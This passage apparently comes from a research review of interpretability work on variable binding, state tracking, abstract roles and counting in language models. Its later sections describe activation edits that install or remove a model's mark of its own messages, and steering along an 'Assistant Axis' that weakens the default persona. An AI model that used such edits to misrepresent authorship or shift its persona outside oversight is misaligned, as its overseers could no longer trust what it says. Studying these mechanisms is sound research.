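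"Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks."

A model asked what Bob prepares should answer "drinks". This is difficult because "food" completes two facts, that Alice prepares it and that Bob consumes it. Both people appear before "food", so their vectors can't contain it.

They compared this with two controls. The *separated* version gives each fact its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." The *flipped* version puts the object first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob," so the vector at "Alice" can store the link to preparing food and the vector at "Bob" the link to consuming it.

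On the original sentences, Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, which is 50% because only the two objects counted as answers. Larger open-weight models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made frequent mistakes. Even a score of 75% would not show that a model had understood the sentence, because a model that stored only one of the two facts about each object would answer half of the questions correctly and could get half of the rest right by guessing.

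Most models were nearly perfect on the separated version and much better on the flipped version than on the original. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both frontier models when Bogdan and Lindsey tested them, did best on the original sentences. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are also closed models but struggled, so the divide is not simply between open and closed models. All models had to answer without reasoning first. A model that can reason in writing could restate the sentence as four simple ones and avoid the problem.

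Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three ways the successful models might do it. The models could form one combined vector for "Alice prepares" and another for "Bob consumes", and add both at "food". They could keep each person and verb together in a separate slot. Or they could store one fact at "food" and the other at the period. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that the earlier name could also serve as an address that a later word links to. No one has looked inside the successful models as they process these sentences.

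The controls also don't fully rule out another explanation. Sentences like the original are rare in ordinary text, while passives like the flipped version are common, so some models may fail at the grammar rather than at storing two facts in one vector.

### When the facts change

The people in these lists keep the same traits throughout. In a program, moving from Alice to Bob would be `current = bob`, while changing Bob's trait would be `bob.trait = "calm"`. A model might handle the first kind of update but not the second.

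In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (ICML 2026), Zilu Tang, Qiao Zhao and colleagues studied the second kind. Each of their texts lists the contents of seven boxes, describes objects being put in, removed or moved, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They ran most of the experiments on CodeLlama-13B and repeated many of them on Llama-3.1-70B.

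A model that kept a running state would represent the contents of every box when it reached the last word. Tang and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict which box each object was in, and another to predict whether it was in the box the question was about. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set stayed below 30% accuracy, with chance at about 12%. The second reached almost 90%, with chance at about 50%.

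This comparison alone is not decisive, because the model doesn't need the contents of the other six boxes at the last word. It might store a running state at the box numbers in the earlier instructions, where each change happens. Tang and colleagues also probed those positions. Only 13% of the objects their probes placed in a box were actually there, and the probes found only 29% of the objects each box did contain. At the last word, these figures were 57% and 63%.

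Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant statements at the last word and combines them in parallel. If it worked through the changes one layer at a time after the question appears, the contents before the final change should be easiest to read in earlier layers than the final contents are, but they weren't. They contrast this with small models that other researchers trained on sequences of swaps, which did combine the changes layer by layer.

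When an instruction removes an object from a box, CodeLlama's activations at the object's name encode the removal. When Tang and colleagues erased this signal in an early layer, the model again listed the object as being in the box. Probes could decode the removal even more accurately at the box number, but erasing it there had no effect. The signal that affects the model's answer is therefore tied to the object rather than to the pair of object and box. If so, removing a hat from one box should make the model less likely to list a hat in any other.

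The table shows three situations in which this shortcut gives the wrong answer, and how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and an instruction removes it from Box 0, where it never was. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and an instruction removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
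| An instruction removes the peach from Box 1, and the next puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark corrected 59–74% of the failures in the first two situations. The larger model's 1% in the third situation shows that a later instruction can override the mark, so this model does not rely on the shortcut alone.

These models were also unreliable at the basic task. Tang and colleagues ran the probes without worked examples, and in that setting Llama answered only 26–56% of the questions correctly, depending on the number of changes. Oh and Demberg reached a similar conclusion about swapped boxes, and their evidence is stronger on this point because three of their four models answered at least 99% of questions correctly. Patching the period right after the swap affected only one box, while patching the position where the answer begins had a stronger effect, whichever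 box the question was about.

A more powerful probe may track the state itself, so its high accuracy would not show that the language model keeps a running state. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, gives an example using texts about people who carry objects between rooms. A linear probe on the vector at the end of each sentence in Qwen2.5-7B located the objects correctly only 42.0% of the time. A decoder that tracked people and holders from sentence to sentence, and assumed that a held object is wherever its holder is, reached 98.1%. But the same decoder reached 98.5% when Liu gave it only the input word vectors of each sentence, before the language model had processed them, so the decoder was doing the tracking itself.

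### A log instead of a running state

The two sets of results are consistent if the model keeps something like a log. At each word, it records what the text says about the current entity, along with a partial copy of what the text said about the previous one. Each position has its own vector, so when Bob becomes the current entity, the current-entity slot at Alice's words still holds the information about Alice. To answer a question about Alice, the model attends back to those words. It handles the boxes in the same way, except that it must combine several entries about the same box.

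The prior-entity slot mostly reaches back only one entity, and the model doesn't use it for plain facts, so it is not the missing running state. Emotions also seem to be recorded locally. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting record of a character's emotional state at later words, though the model can recover it by attending to earlier ones. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) describes something similar for a flower that is red in reality and purple in a painting. The model looks back at the appropriate color when it is needed to answer a question.

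Unlike a variable, a log keeps its old values, which can take attention away from the current one. Suppose the current value's attention score is 1 and every old value's score is 0. With one old value, the current one receives e/(e + 1), or 73% of the attention they share. With four old values, it receives e/(e + 4), or 40%, even though its score is still the highest.

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on texts that kept reassigning a variable, and 331 of the model's 333 wrong answers were old values of that variable. The model did almost perfectly on equally long texts without reassignments. In a related test with changing preferences, when the model answered with an old value, a probe at the answer position still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8%. Redirecting attention to the current value corrected most of these errors, so the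 model had the current value but selected an old one.

Newer models can also fail when working this way, at least when the log is very long. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 records of 2,048 operations and asked about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus answered 18, although nine of Opus's answers hit the length limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when they were given the final state. Reconstructing the state was therefore the hard part, but the experiment doesn't show how the models attempted it.

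It is also unclear whether the current-entity slot tracks an entity or just the most recent text. *Slot Machines* gives each character one continuous description, so "Bob is brave" and "the last few sentences suggest bravery" are true at the same points in the text. A text that described Alice, then Bob, and then returned to Alice without repeating her trait would distinguish the two possibilities. If the slot tracks the entity, it should hold Alice's trait again as soon as her name reappears.

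## Roles that any word can fill: pattern, program and counting tasks

In most of the experiments so far, the words themselves gave hints about their roles. Names were entities, foods were attributes, and a chef is a more likely subject than an onion. A model that combines many such hints can look as if it has a variable. Tasks built from arbitrary words remove the hints:

```
dog cup dog
lamp tree lamp
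fish road ...
```

After "dog cup dog", "lamp tree lamp" and "fish road", the next word should be "fish", because each group repeats its first word. After "dog cup cup", "lamp tree tree" and "fish road", it should be "road". Researchers call these patterns ABA and ABB. Any word can be A or B, so the word "fish" alone doesn't show which role it fills. A mark for role A is useful in this task only if it works for every filler, which is the first of the five tests for a variable. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues used such patterns to argue that seven-month-old infants can learn abstract rules.

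### Three groups of attention heads

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1 70B two complete lines and an unfinished third, all made of random tokens. The model completed 95% of them correctly. They traced this ability to three groups of attention heads:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, act at the last word of each complete line. They attend to the earlier word that matches it and pass on that word's place in the line rather than its identity. The second "dog" in "dog cup dog" thus receives a mark for role A.
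2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last words of the complete lines and use the marks there to predict the role of the missing word.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in the later layers, find the word with that role in the unfinished line and copy it to the output.

The predicted role is an address in the sense used earlier, because the retrieval heads use it to locate the word, which stays at its original position.

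To separate roles from words, Yang and colleagues patched activations between prompts like these:

| Prompt | Complete lines | Unfinished line | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | dog cup dog, lamp tree lamp | fish road | fish |
| Other pattern | cup dog dog, tree lamp lamp | road fish | fish |
| Same pattern, last two words exchanged | dog cup dog, lamp tree lamp | road fish | road |

The original prompt and the "other pattern" prompt have the same answer, and their complete lines end in the same words. If a head carries only words, copying its output from one prompt to the other should change nothing. If it carries the role, the model should apply ABB to "fish road" and answer "road", which is the answer to neither prompt. Patching in a head's output from the last prompt in the table should also produce "road", but only if the head carries the word itself.

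The researchers measured the effect of each patch by the change in a logit difference:

score = (logit of "road" − logit of "fish", after the patch) − (the same difference before it)

If "road" is 5 behind "fish" before the patch and 3 behind after it, the score is −3 − (−5) = 2. The heads with clearly positive scores appeared in the expected order, from early to late layers. A positive score doesn't mean the answer changed, so the removal experiments are important additional evidence. When Yang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads of any one group, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers had this effect only when almost no heads were left.

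### How abstract are the roles?

The symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads produced similar outputs whenever the role was the same, but these outputs also kept some information about the word. A linear probe trained on one set of words distinguished A from B in a completely different set with over 98% accuracy, so part of the output marks the role regardless of the word. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that the model more likely approximates the three steps than carries them out exactly.

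The roles may also be less abstract than A and B, and closer to positions in the line. In the unfinished line, A is always the first word and B the second, so the task can't distinguish "role A" from "first in the line". Yang and colleagues also tried longer patterns, such as AABA and ABCC. In these, the queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads correlated more strongly with a word's place in the line (0.63 and 0.73) than with the role of the word before it (0.33 and 0.29). Such positional roles resemble the ranks that models seem to use to bind names to foods.

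The symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. Scores for the two kinds of head had a correlation of only 0.11. *Function vectors* represent a task that the model has inferred from examples, such as "give the opposite". Symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.86 with a measure of how much each head contributes to function vectors, so the symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that contribute most to function vectors.

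Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, traced the three stages in three model families and found them operating well before the models had seen enough examples to be accurate. Patching in activations from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example, and from 1% to 56% on prompts with none. Patches at the induction stage worked even between prompts that shared no tokens, which is good causal evidence that the signal doesn't depend on the filler.

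Yang and colleagues found all three groups of heads in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models they tested. These models answered almost perfectly when given ten examples. The GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads.

The researchers also tested Llama-3.1 70B on two harder tasks: replacing a letter with its successor or predecessor, as in changing "i j k" to "i j l", and giving a synonym or an antonym. The three stages appeared again, but often in different heads. For the symbolic induction heads, the scores on synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63, so heads that helped with one tended not to help with the other. Like GPT-2 Small's separate circuits for verbs and reflexive pronouns, these results give no sign of a single shared variable.

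### Varied training data

Llama's training text was too large and mixed to show why such heads develop. Melody Zixuan Li and Taylor Webb trained small networks from scratch on the pattern task in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* Their main model had the same design as GPT-2 Small. Each prompt contained one complete line and two words of the next.

To change the role, they edited the vector h at the last word of the complete line, in every layer at once:

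h' = h − mean(A) + mean(B)

Here mean(A) is the average vector at that position over 1,000 ABA prompts, and mean(B) is the average over 1,000 ABB prompts. Both sets contained the same words, so the difference between the averages reflects the pattern, not the words. The *flip rate* is how often the edited model gives the answer that the other pattern requires.

| What varied | Less variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
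|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words or more | near 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The result for 200 prompts is unsurprising, because those models memorized their training data and failed on new prompts. The model with 100 words and two patterns solved new prompts, but the edit rarely changed its answer. It had apparently learned a statistical shortcut that did not use a general mark for the role.

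In another experiment, Li and Webb tied words to roles during training. If "dog" is always A and "cup" is always B, a model can learn the role of each word without comparing words within a line. As the share of tied words rose from 0% to 100%, the flip rate fell from 98% to near 0%. The models still did almost perfectly on prompts like those in training, but they did badly when the roles were reversed, so that "dog" had to be B and "cup" had to be A. Li and Webb measured the flip rate on these reversed prompts, so part of its decline may reflect the models' trouble with them. Models with larger vocabularies handled reversed roles well even when every word had been tied to one role, perhaps because a general rule is then easier to learn than thousands of separate associations.

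Some models first solved the task with a shortcut and switched to general roles much later. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the main model's flip rate was still 0% when the model first solved the task, and it rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. Larger models do not always develop general roles sooner. A tiny model with two layers already had a flip rate of 96% when it first solved the task, and Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the shortcut.

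### The same signature in different networks

Li and Webb's main model had symbol abstraction heads in its first layer, but not the other two groups found in Llama. It seems to have selected the answer by rotating the vector at the end of the prompt. Suppose that vector is (3, 5), where 3 represents the A word, 5 represents the B word, and the output depends only on the second number. For ABB, the model can leave the vector unchanged and output B. For ABA, it can rotate the vector a quarter turn to (−5, 3) and output A.

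The evidence for this rotation comes from probes. Li and Webb trained a probe on ABA prompts to predict whether the first word of the unfinished line was the answer, then tested it on ABB prompts, and vice versa. The probe detected the word's role in the early layers and whether the word was the correct answer from layer 7 on. They did not test whether changing the rotation would change the output accordingly.

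The high flip rate did not depend on the transformer design. Li and Webb trained a plain MLP with no attention, which received all five words as one long vector. It needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer, but the edit flipped its answers 100% of the time in all five runs. This result is less specific because the MLP has no separate vector for each word, so the edit had to change the whole hidden vector. It shows that the network has a signal for the pattern that works with any words, but not that the signal belongs to a particular word. Li and Webb say they don't know how the MLP implements it.

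Both networks also reached a flip rate of 100% on a binding task, where the input contained two pairs, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall", and the correct output was the attribute paired with a given name. Fixing each word as either a name or an attribute lowered the transformer's rate to 44%.

A flip rate of 100% could occur even if the model uses something simpler than a full variable. With only two patterns, the difference between mean(A) and mean(B) could be a flag for "this is an ABB prompt". The edit changes which word the model copies, but does not put a new word into a slot.

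### Following variables through a program

A task with real program variables requires more than one such choice. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on programs of 17 lines. The last line asks for the value of one variable, as in this shortened example:

```
k = 2
m = 7
j = k
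b = j
w = j
#w:
```

The answer is 2, because w equals j, j equals k, and k equals 2. The full programs required one to four such steps and contained other chains as distractors. The letters and digits were arbitrary, so the model couldn't learn that w usually equals 2.

The model learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it had learned only to answer with a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, mainly because the model began answering with the number on the first line. This shortcut often worked because long chains tended to start near the top, as the one in the example does. Finally, accuracy rose above 99.9%.

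Wu and colleagues traced the general method by changing the number at the start of the chain and patching one position at a time. If the example had "k = 5" instead, a patch that carries the new value should make the model answer 5. They found that the value moves along the chain, so in the example it would go from "2" to the "k" in "j = k", then to the "j" in "w = j", and then to the last line. One attention head in layer 8 handled both the second and third steps of longer chains, which suggests that different steps use a similar representation.

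The trained model still used the old shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, an early layer moved the number directly to the end of the program. This shortcut was less reliable when the researchers changed the program length. For programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, accuracy dropped sharply if the answer was on the first line but stayed high if it was further down.

The model also represented names and values separately. At the right-hand side of an assignment, 10 principal components held the number and 26 held the variable's name. Swapping only these components had the predicted effect in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names. These subspaces are more like variables than the mark for ABA or ABB is, because each can hold many values and the two can change independently.

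But the model doesn't seem to keep a table of all the variables. Linear probes at the ends of lines recovered the value of an assigned variable at most 31% of the time, and the complete set of values only 9% of the time. The model probably tracks only the links that are needed, much as the models in the previous section looked up facts when a question required them. Wu and colleagues report no programs that assign a second value to the same letter, so their results provide little evidence on whether a new value replaces the old one.

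Their account is also incomplete for long chains. With four steps, patching no longer had an effect at the later positions in the chain. Yet the model did well on chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was not near the top, and its 12 layers are too few to follow 13 links at one link per layer. It may combine links in parallel. One layer could derive "w = k" from "w = j" and "j = k" while also shortening the rest of the chain. If each layer halves the chain, four layers are enough for 16 steps.

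### Keeping a count

Counting tasks test whether a network updates a variable, because the count has to change with every new token. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained networks to read between 1 and 20 items and then a signal, produce the same number of responses, and stop. A simple program for this task adds 1 to a count for each item, subtracts 1 for each response, and stops at 0.

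The researchers compared transformers with two types of recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single state vector at each step. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a subspace for the count. The table shows how often the network behaved as the program predicted after a swap.

| Network | Items and responses use different tokens | They use the same token |
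|---|---|---|
| GRU | 95% | 37% |
| LSTM | 99% | 96% |
| Two-layer transformer | 13% | 12% |

The same type of network can thus have a good count variable in one task and a poor one in a nearly identical task. In the GRU that used the same token for items and responses, the state moved in one direction while reading the items, jumped back to the start of a parallel line, and moved in the same direction again during the responses instead of reversing. Its speed the second time depended on how many items it had read.

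Grant and colleagues then allowed any reversible linear map instead of only rotations, which raised this GRU's score from 37% to 99%. But a different program, with separate counts for items and responses, also scored at least 97%, so the more flexible map had the drawback described earlier. Choosing neurons by correlation was no better. In one small LSTM, two neurons closely followed the count, but swapping both had the predicted effect only 40% of the time.

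Even in the GRUs with a good count variable, the variable worked less well for large numbers than for small ones, and swaps failed more often when the old and new counts were far apart. Grant and colleagues therefore call these variables "graded", unlike a variable in a program, which would hold 17 as reliably as 3. The networks had more practice with small numbers, since every count to 17 passes through 3, and this may explain some of the difference.

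### Why a shallow transformer counts again each time

A transformer can't update a running count the way a recurrent network does. To add 1 to the count at the previous position, an attention head has to read that count after an earlier layer has computed it. Each update takes another layer, so two layers are too few to count to 20 this way.

The transformers instead computed the answer from scratch at each position. Suppose each item contributes 1 to the attention output and each response contributes −1, all with equal weight. After three items and two responses, the average is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, so the model should continue. After the third response, it is (3 − 3)/6 = 0, so the model should stop.

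Grant and colleagues tested whether the transformers carried a count forward by replacing the entire vector at the latest position after the first layer with one from another sequence. The model still behaved as the original sequence required in 96% of cases, so later positions did not depend on any count that vector held. In a simpler one-layer transformer, adding or removing the contribution of a single token changed the stopping point exactly as predicted.

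This limit on running counts applies to shallow models. A model with 80 layers could in principle update a count dozens of times, and any transformer that writes down its count as it goes can read the count back as input. But correct counting, like correct grammar, is not evidence that a model stores a variable.

### From arbitrary tokens to ordinary sentences

Most of the networks in this section were trained on a single task until they mastered it. Grant and colleagues caution that networks tend to match simple programs in narrow settings like these, which are far less complex than real experience. Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025), in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, report that even a two-layer model can learn abstract templates. But Li and Webb's models show that a network can solve such a task with or without a general role, so a simple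 task does not guarantee that the network will learn one.

The results for Llama-3.1 70B carry more weight because no one trained it specifically to complete ABA patterns, so it must have acquired the necessary parts from ordinary training. It is uncertain whether the model also uses them when it reads ordinary sentences.

Li and Webb's experiments suggest why a large language model might learn general roles and why it might learn shortcuts. Large vocabularies and many patterns favored general roles in their models, and ordinary language has both. But ordinary language also ties words to roles, which favored shortcuts. For example, "chef" is the subject of "chop" far more often than "onion" is. A large model might learn both general roles and shortcuts, as the program model did, and use a general role only when the usual associations fail. That would fit the earlier finding that BERT and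 GPT-2 represent typical subjects from the first layers but need several more layers for atypical ones.

The format of the prompt may matter too. Yang and colleagues' patterns had the same separators in every line, while the words in a sentence have no fixed places. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that edits to function vectors can change a model's behavior but not work the same way in different input formats. Since function vectors come largely from the same heads as the predicted role, that role may also depend on the format.

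Nonsense words would make tests of real grammar as strict as these tasks. In "The blick daxed the wug", word meanings don't suggest which noun is the agent. Researchers could fit a direction for the agent on ordinary sentences, then use nonsense sentences like this one in the active-passive swap proposed earlier.

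## Whose message it is: directions that mark the speaker

A chat model reads a conversation as one text. The chat template puts a header before each message to name its source, which is the user, the assistant (the model itself) or the system (usually a developer's instructions). If those instructions tell the model to talk like a pirate and the user replies in the same style, the model's and the user's messages have different sources but the same character. A direction could therefore mark either the source of a message or its character.

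The current-entity and prior-entity slots can't record a message's source, because they are relative to the current turn. The emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are relative too, and they seem to switch from one speaker to the other at the header. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion readings at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins, predicted the readings in the reply (r = 0.87) better than readings at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59). For the emotion's source to be identifiable later, the activations must also include something that marks the message itself.

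### The same text from three sources

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked for such a mark. They wrote 150 neutral descriptions without "I" or "you" and placed each one in an assistant, a user and a system message. The text was identical, so only the header and some formatting differed. They model the vector at each token as

h = c + s·u + ε

where c is the content and the ongoing computation, s is 1 for the model's own messages and 0 for all others, and ε is everything else. They call the offset u the *self-index*. "Own" here means only that the header says "assistant", since the models had not written any of these texts.

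If there is such an offset, the user and system versions of a text should lie close together and the assistant version should stand apart. Li and colleagues measured this with a ratio of distances:

R = d(user, system) / average of d(assistant, user) and d(assistant, system)

With distances of 2, 8 and 8, R is 0.25. The same ratio was also computed with the user, and then the system, as the odd one out. A layer carries the self-index if the ratio is smallest with the assistant as the odd one out for at least 80% of the 75 test texts. A model has a self-index if at least one layer after the first third of its layers meets this criterion.

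Thirteen of 25 open-weight models passed. This is weak evidence by itself, because one of the three roles will usually be furthest from the other two. If the three headers had unrelated effects, that role would be the assistant in about a third of models.

The difference between the assistant version and the others also lasts longer than other differences. In Qwen3.8-27B, which passed at all 64 layers, it was as large in the last third of the message as in the first. Over the same span, the difference between the user and system versions fell by half, and the effect of changing one ordinary word before the text fell by about 60%.

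### Recognizing a message

Li and colleagues then asked each model who had written the message: "you", the user or the system. They counted a model as recognizing its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for those than for either other kind. Seven models did, and all seven were among the 13 with a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of this would be

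C(13,7) / C(25,7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k models from n. Six models had the self-index without recognizing their messages, and 12 had neither. The calculation treats the models as independent, although four of the seven recognizers come from just two developers. It also depends on the 80% threshold. At 70%, 16 models have a self-index and the probability is 0.024.

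The models' recognition of their own messages ranged from nearly perfect to barely detectable. After reasoning, gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97% of its own messages and none of the others, while EXAONE-4.0.1-32B answered "you" for 17% of its own and at most 5% of the others.

Formatting may explain part of the result. The templates of all seven recognizers add something to the assistant's earlier messages, such as an empty block where the model's reasoning would have been. When Li and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning and left out this block, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10, and the self-index remained at only nine layers. With reasoning, the model still answered "you" 63% of the time.

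But recognition doesn't always depend on such formatting. Gemma-4-31B, whose template adds none, recognized its own messages when they answered a user's request, but not when they opened the conversation. The mark may combine several signs that a message came from the assistant, including its place in the conversation.

### Removing and installing the mark

To test whether the models use the mark, Li and colleagues found the eight directions at each layer along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. They then swapped the readings along these directions, as in an interchange intervention, but between two versions of the same text. *Removal* gives an assistant message the readings of the user version, and *installation* does the opposite. They fitted the directions on one set of texts and tested them on another. They tested five models in one mode each and Qwen3.8-27B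 both with and without reasoning, for a total of seven configurations.

The effect of each edit is reported as the share of the original gap it closed. For example, gpt-oss-20b answered "you" for 77% of assistant messages and 0% of user messages, so an installation that raises the rate for user messages to 46% closes 60% of the gap. Removal closed 90–130% of the gap and installation closed 9–126%. A value above 100% means the edit overshot the other version's rate.

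Removal along the fitted directions changed the rate of "you" by at least 17 percentage points, while swapping eight random directions changed it by at most 15. The difference is small for the models that barely recognized their messages but large for the others. The models still correctly answered at least 93% of unrelated questions, which asked for the last number in the message or the product of two numbers.

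The mark behaves like a flag for whether a message is the model's own, rather than a variable with the values user, system and assistant. In the Qwen and gpt-oss configurations, swapping the readings of user and system messages raised the rate of "you" by at most 10 points. These models read the mark mainly at the tokens that close the message, before the last third of the layers.

### A game that never asks who wrote what

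A direction that affects only the answer to "Who wrote this?" might have no other use in the model. Li and colleagues therefore devised a number-guessing game in which one player, the setter, picks a secret number and the other guesses it. In one message, the writer claims to be the setter. If the assistant wrote that message, the model should reply "Go ahead", and if the user wrote it, the model should guess a number. The model therefore has to use information about who wrote the message, although no one asks for it.

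The table compares the two tasks. For the game, it gives the percentage-point change in the share of games in which the model acted as the setter. Where there are two numbers, they come from two versions of the instructions.

| Model | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation | Game after removal | Game after installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 100% | 65% | 0, 0 | +5, +25 |
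| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 99% | 71% | −41, −4 | 0, 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99% | 60% | −53, −36 | +56, +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 52% | −100 | +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 9% | −8, 0 | +52, +66 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 130% | 126% | – | – |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 90% | 103% | – | – |

The last two models have no game results because, even without edits, they usually acted as the setter when the user had claimed that role. In the rest, every effect was zero or had the predicted sign, and random directions changed the share by at most 2 points. This is good evidence that more than one later computation uses the mark. But several effects are small or zero, so these eight directions are probably not the only source of the information.

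### Why removal works better than installation

On the authorship question, removal usually closed more of the gap than installation did. One likely reason is that "you" is not the default answer, so many kinds of damage can stop a model from giving it. When Li and colleagues swapped 64 random directions per layer, removal closed 8–68% of the gap, but installation closed at most 9%.

Eight directions also carry only part of the difference. With 64 fitted directions, installation worked better in all seven configurations. The share of the gap it closed rose from 65% to 107% in Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, but only from 9% to 21% in GLM-5.3-Flash. The edits never changed the header, so after an installation the model could still attend to the word "user". But the header can't be decisive by itself, because removal worked with the word "assistant" still there.

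In the game, GLM-5.3-Flash showed the reverse pattern, with installation having a large effect and removal almost none. The two tasks may need different amounts of the mark. Suppose the reading is 0 for a user message and 10 for an assistant message, and an edit moves it 60% of the way. Removal then lowers the reading from 10 to 4, and installation raises it from 0 to 6. If the model answers "you" only above 8, removal succeeds and installation fails. If it acts as the setter above 3, installation succeeds and removal fails. Li and colleagues did not measure such thresholds, but the example shows that the asymmetry can come from how a later step uses the mark, even if the mark itself is symmetrical.

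### The header and the real author

A person may have written the text under an "assistant" header, and a user can paste in text that the model wrote. Models seem to handle real authorship quite differently from the source given in the header. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six open-weight models on German texts by people and by AI. Probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked human texts as more likely to be AI-written. In a pilot test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each recognized at most 14% of their own chat messages as AI-written.

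In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) compared activations on texts by the model and by people, and found a direction that affects claims about real authorship. Adding it made the model claim that it had written a text, and subtracting it made the model deny this. The direction responds to the style of chat models, whereas Li and colleagues kept the style the same and changed the header. It is unclear whether the two directions overlap. In ordinary conversations they would be hard to tell apart, because the assistant's messages have both the header and the style.

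### The Assistant Axis

The assistant's messages all have the same source, but the model can write them as many characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. Each role answered 240 questions under five different instructions. The researchers averaged the activations over each role's answers and did the same for the model's default character, the helpful Assistant. The Assistant Axis is the difference

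v = (average for the default Assistant) − (average over the roles the model fully played)

The main direction along which the roles differed from one another, found without using the Assistant, was similar. Roles like evaluator and reviewer were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the evaluator end.

Steering along the axis changes how fully the model takes on a role. When told to be a debugger and asked for its name, Qwen 3 32B normally said it was Qwen. Steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steered further, it called itself C-17 and spoke of praying to the god of the code. The instructions specified the debugger role, but the model made up Alex Carter, so steering away from the Assistant seems to weaken that persona rather than select a particular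 replacement.

The position on the axis also changes without steering. It stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding and moved away in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variance in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variance in its change since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on where it was before. But a slowly changing position could give the same result, because messages in one conversation tend to share a topic. A sudden change of topic would be a better test.

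### A scale, with the character stored elsewhere

The axis measures how Assistant-like the model is, not which character it is playing. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the Assistant, although the model behaves very differently in the two roles. A later layer that read only the position on this axis could not distinguish them. It took between 4 and 19 dimensions to describe 70% of the variation among the roles, so a variable for the character would need a larger subspace. Lu and colleagues did not test such a subspace by swapping values between roles, for example by replacing a pirate's values with a poet's.

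The same limit applies to a direction for speaking as a user. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same conversations in the user's role and in the assistant's, and took the difference between the average activations for the two roles. Steering toward the user raised the model's score for writing like a real user from 1.51 to 3.76 on a five-point scale. But in simulated tutoring sessions, steering exaggerated how students were supposed to behave and tended to hide the differences between them.

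Even in a larger subspace, one character may not simply replace another. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma-3-4B's default Assistant with four roles: a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog. A feature that makes the model comfort the user was active in at least 99.5% of each character's samples. The roles mostly added features to this shared core, such as ones for teaching or dogs.

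One of the added features, which marks immersion in a role or story, is closer to being on or off than to being graded. It was active in 8% of the Assistant's samples and 91–100% of those for the four roles, and its strength was similar whenever it was active. The smooth Assistant Axis may therefore partly reflect an average over on-or-off features. Characters in stories the model was asked to write had almost none of the Assistant's features in the later layers, so the model represents playing a character differently from writing about one.

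### Does the Assistant have the same axis in every language?

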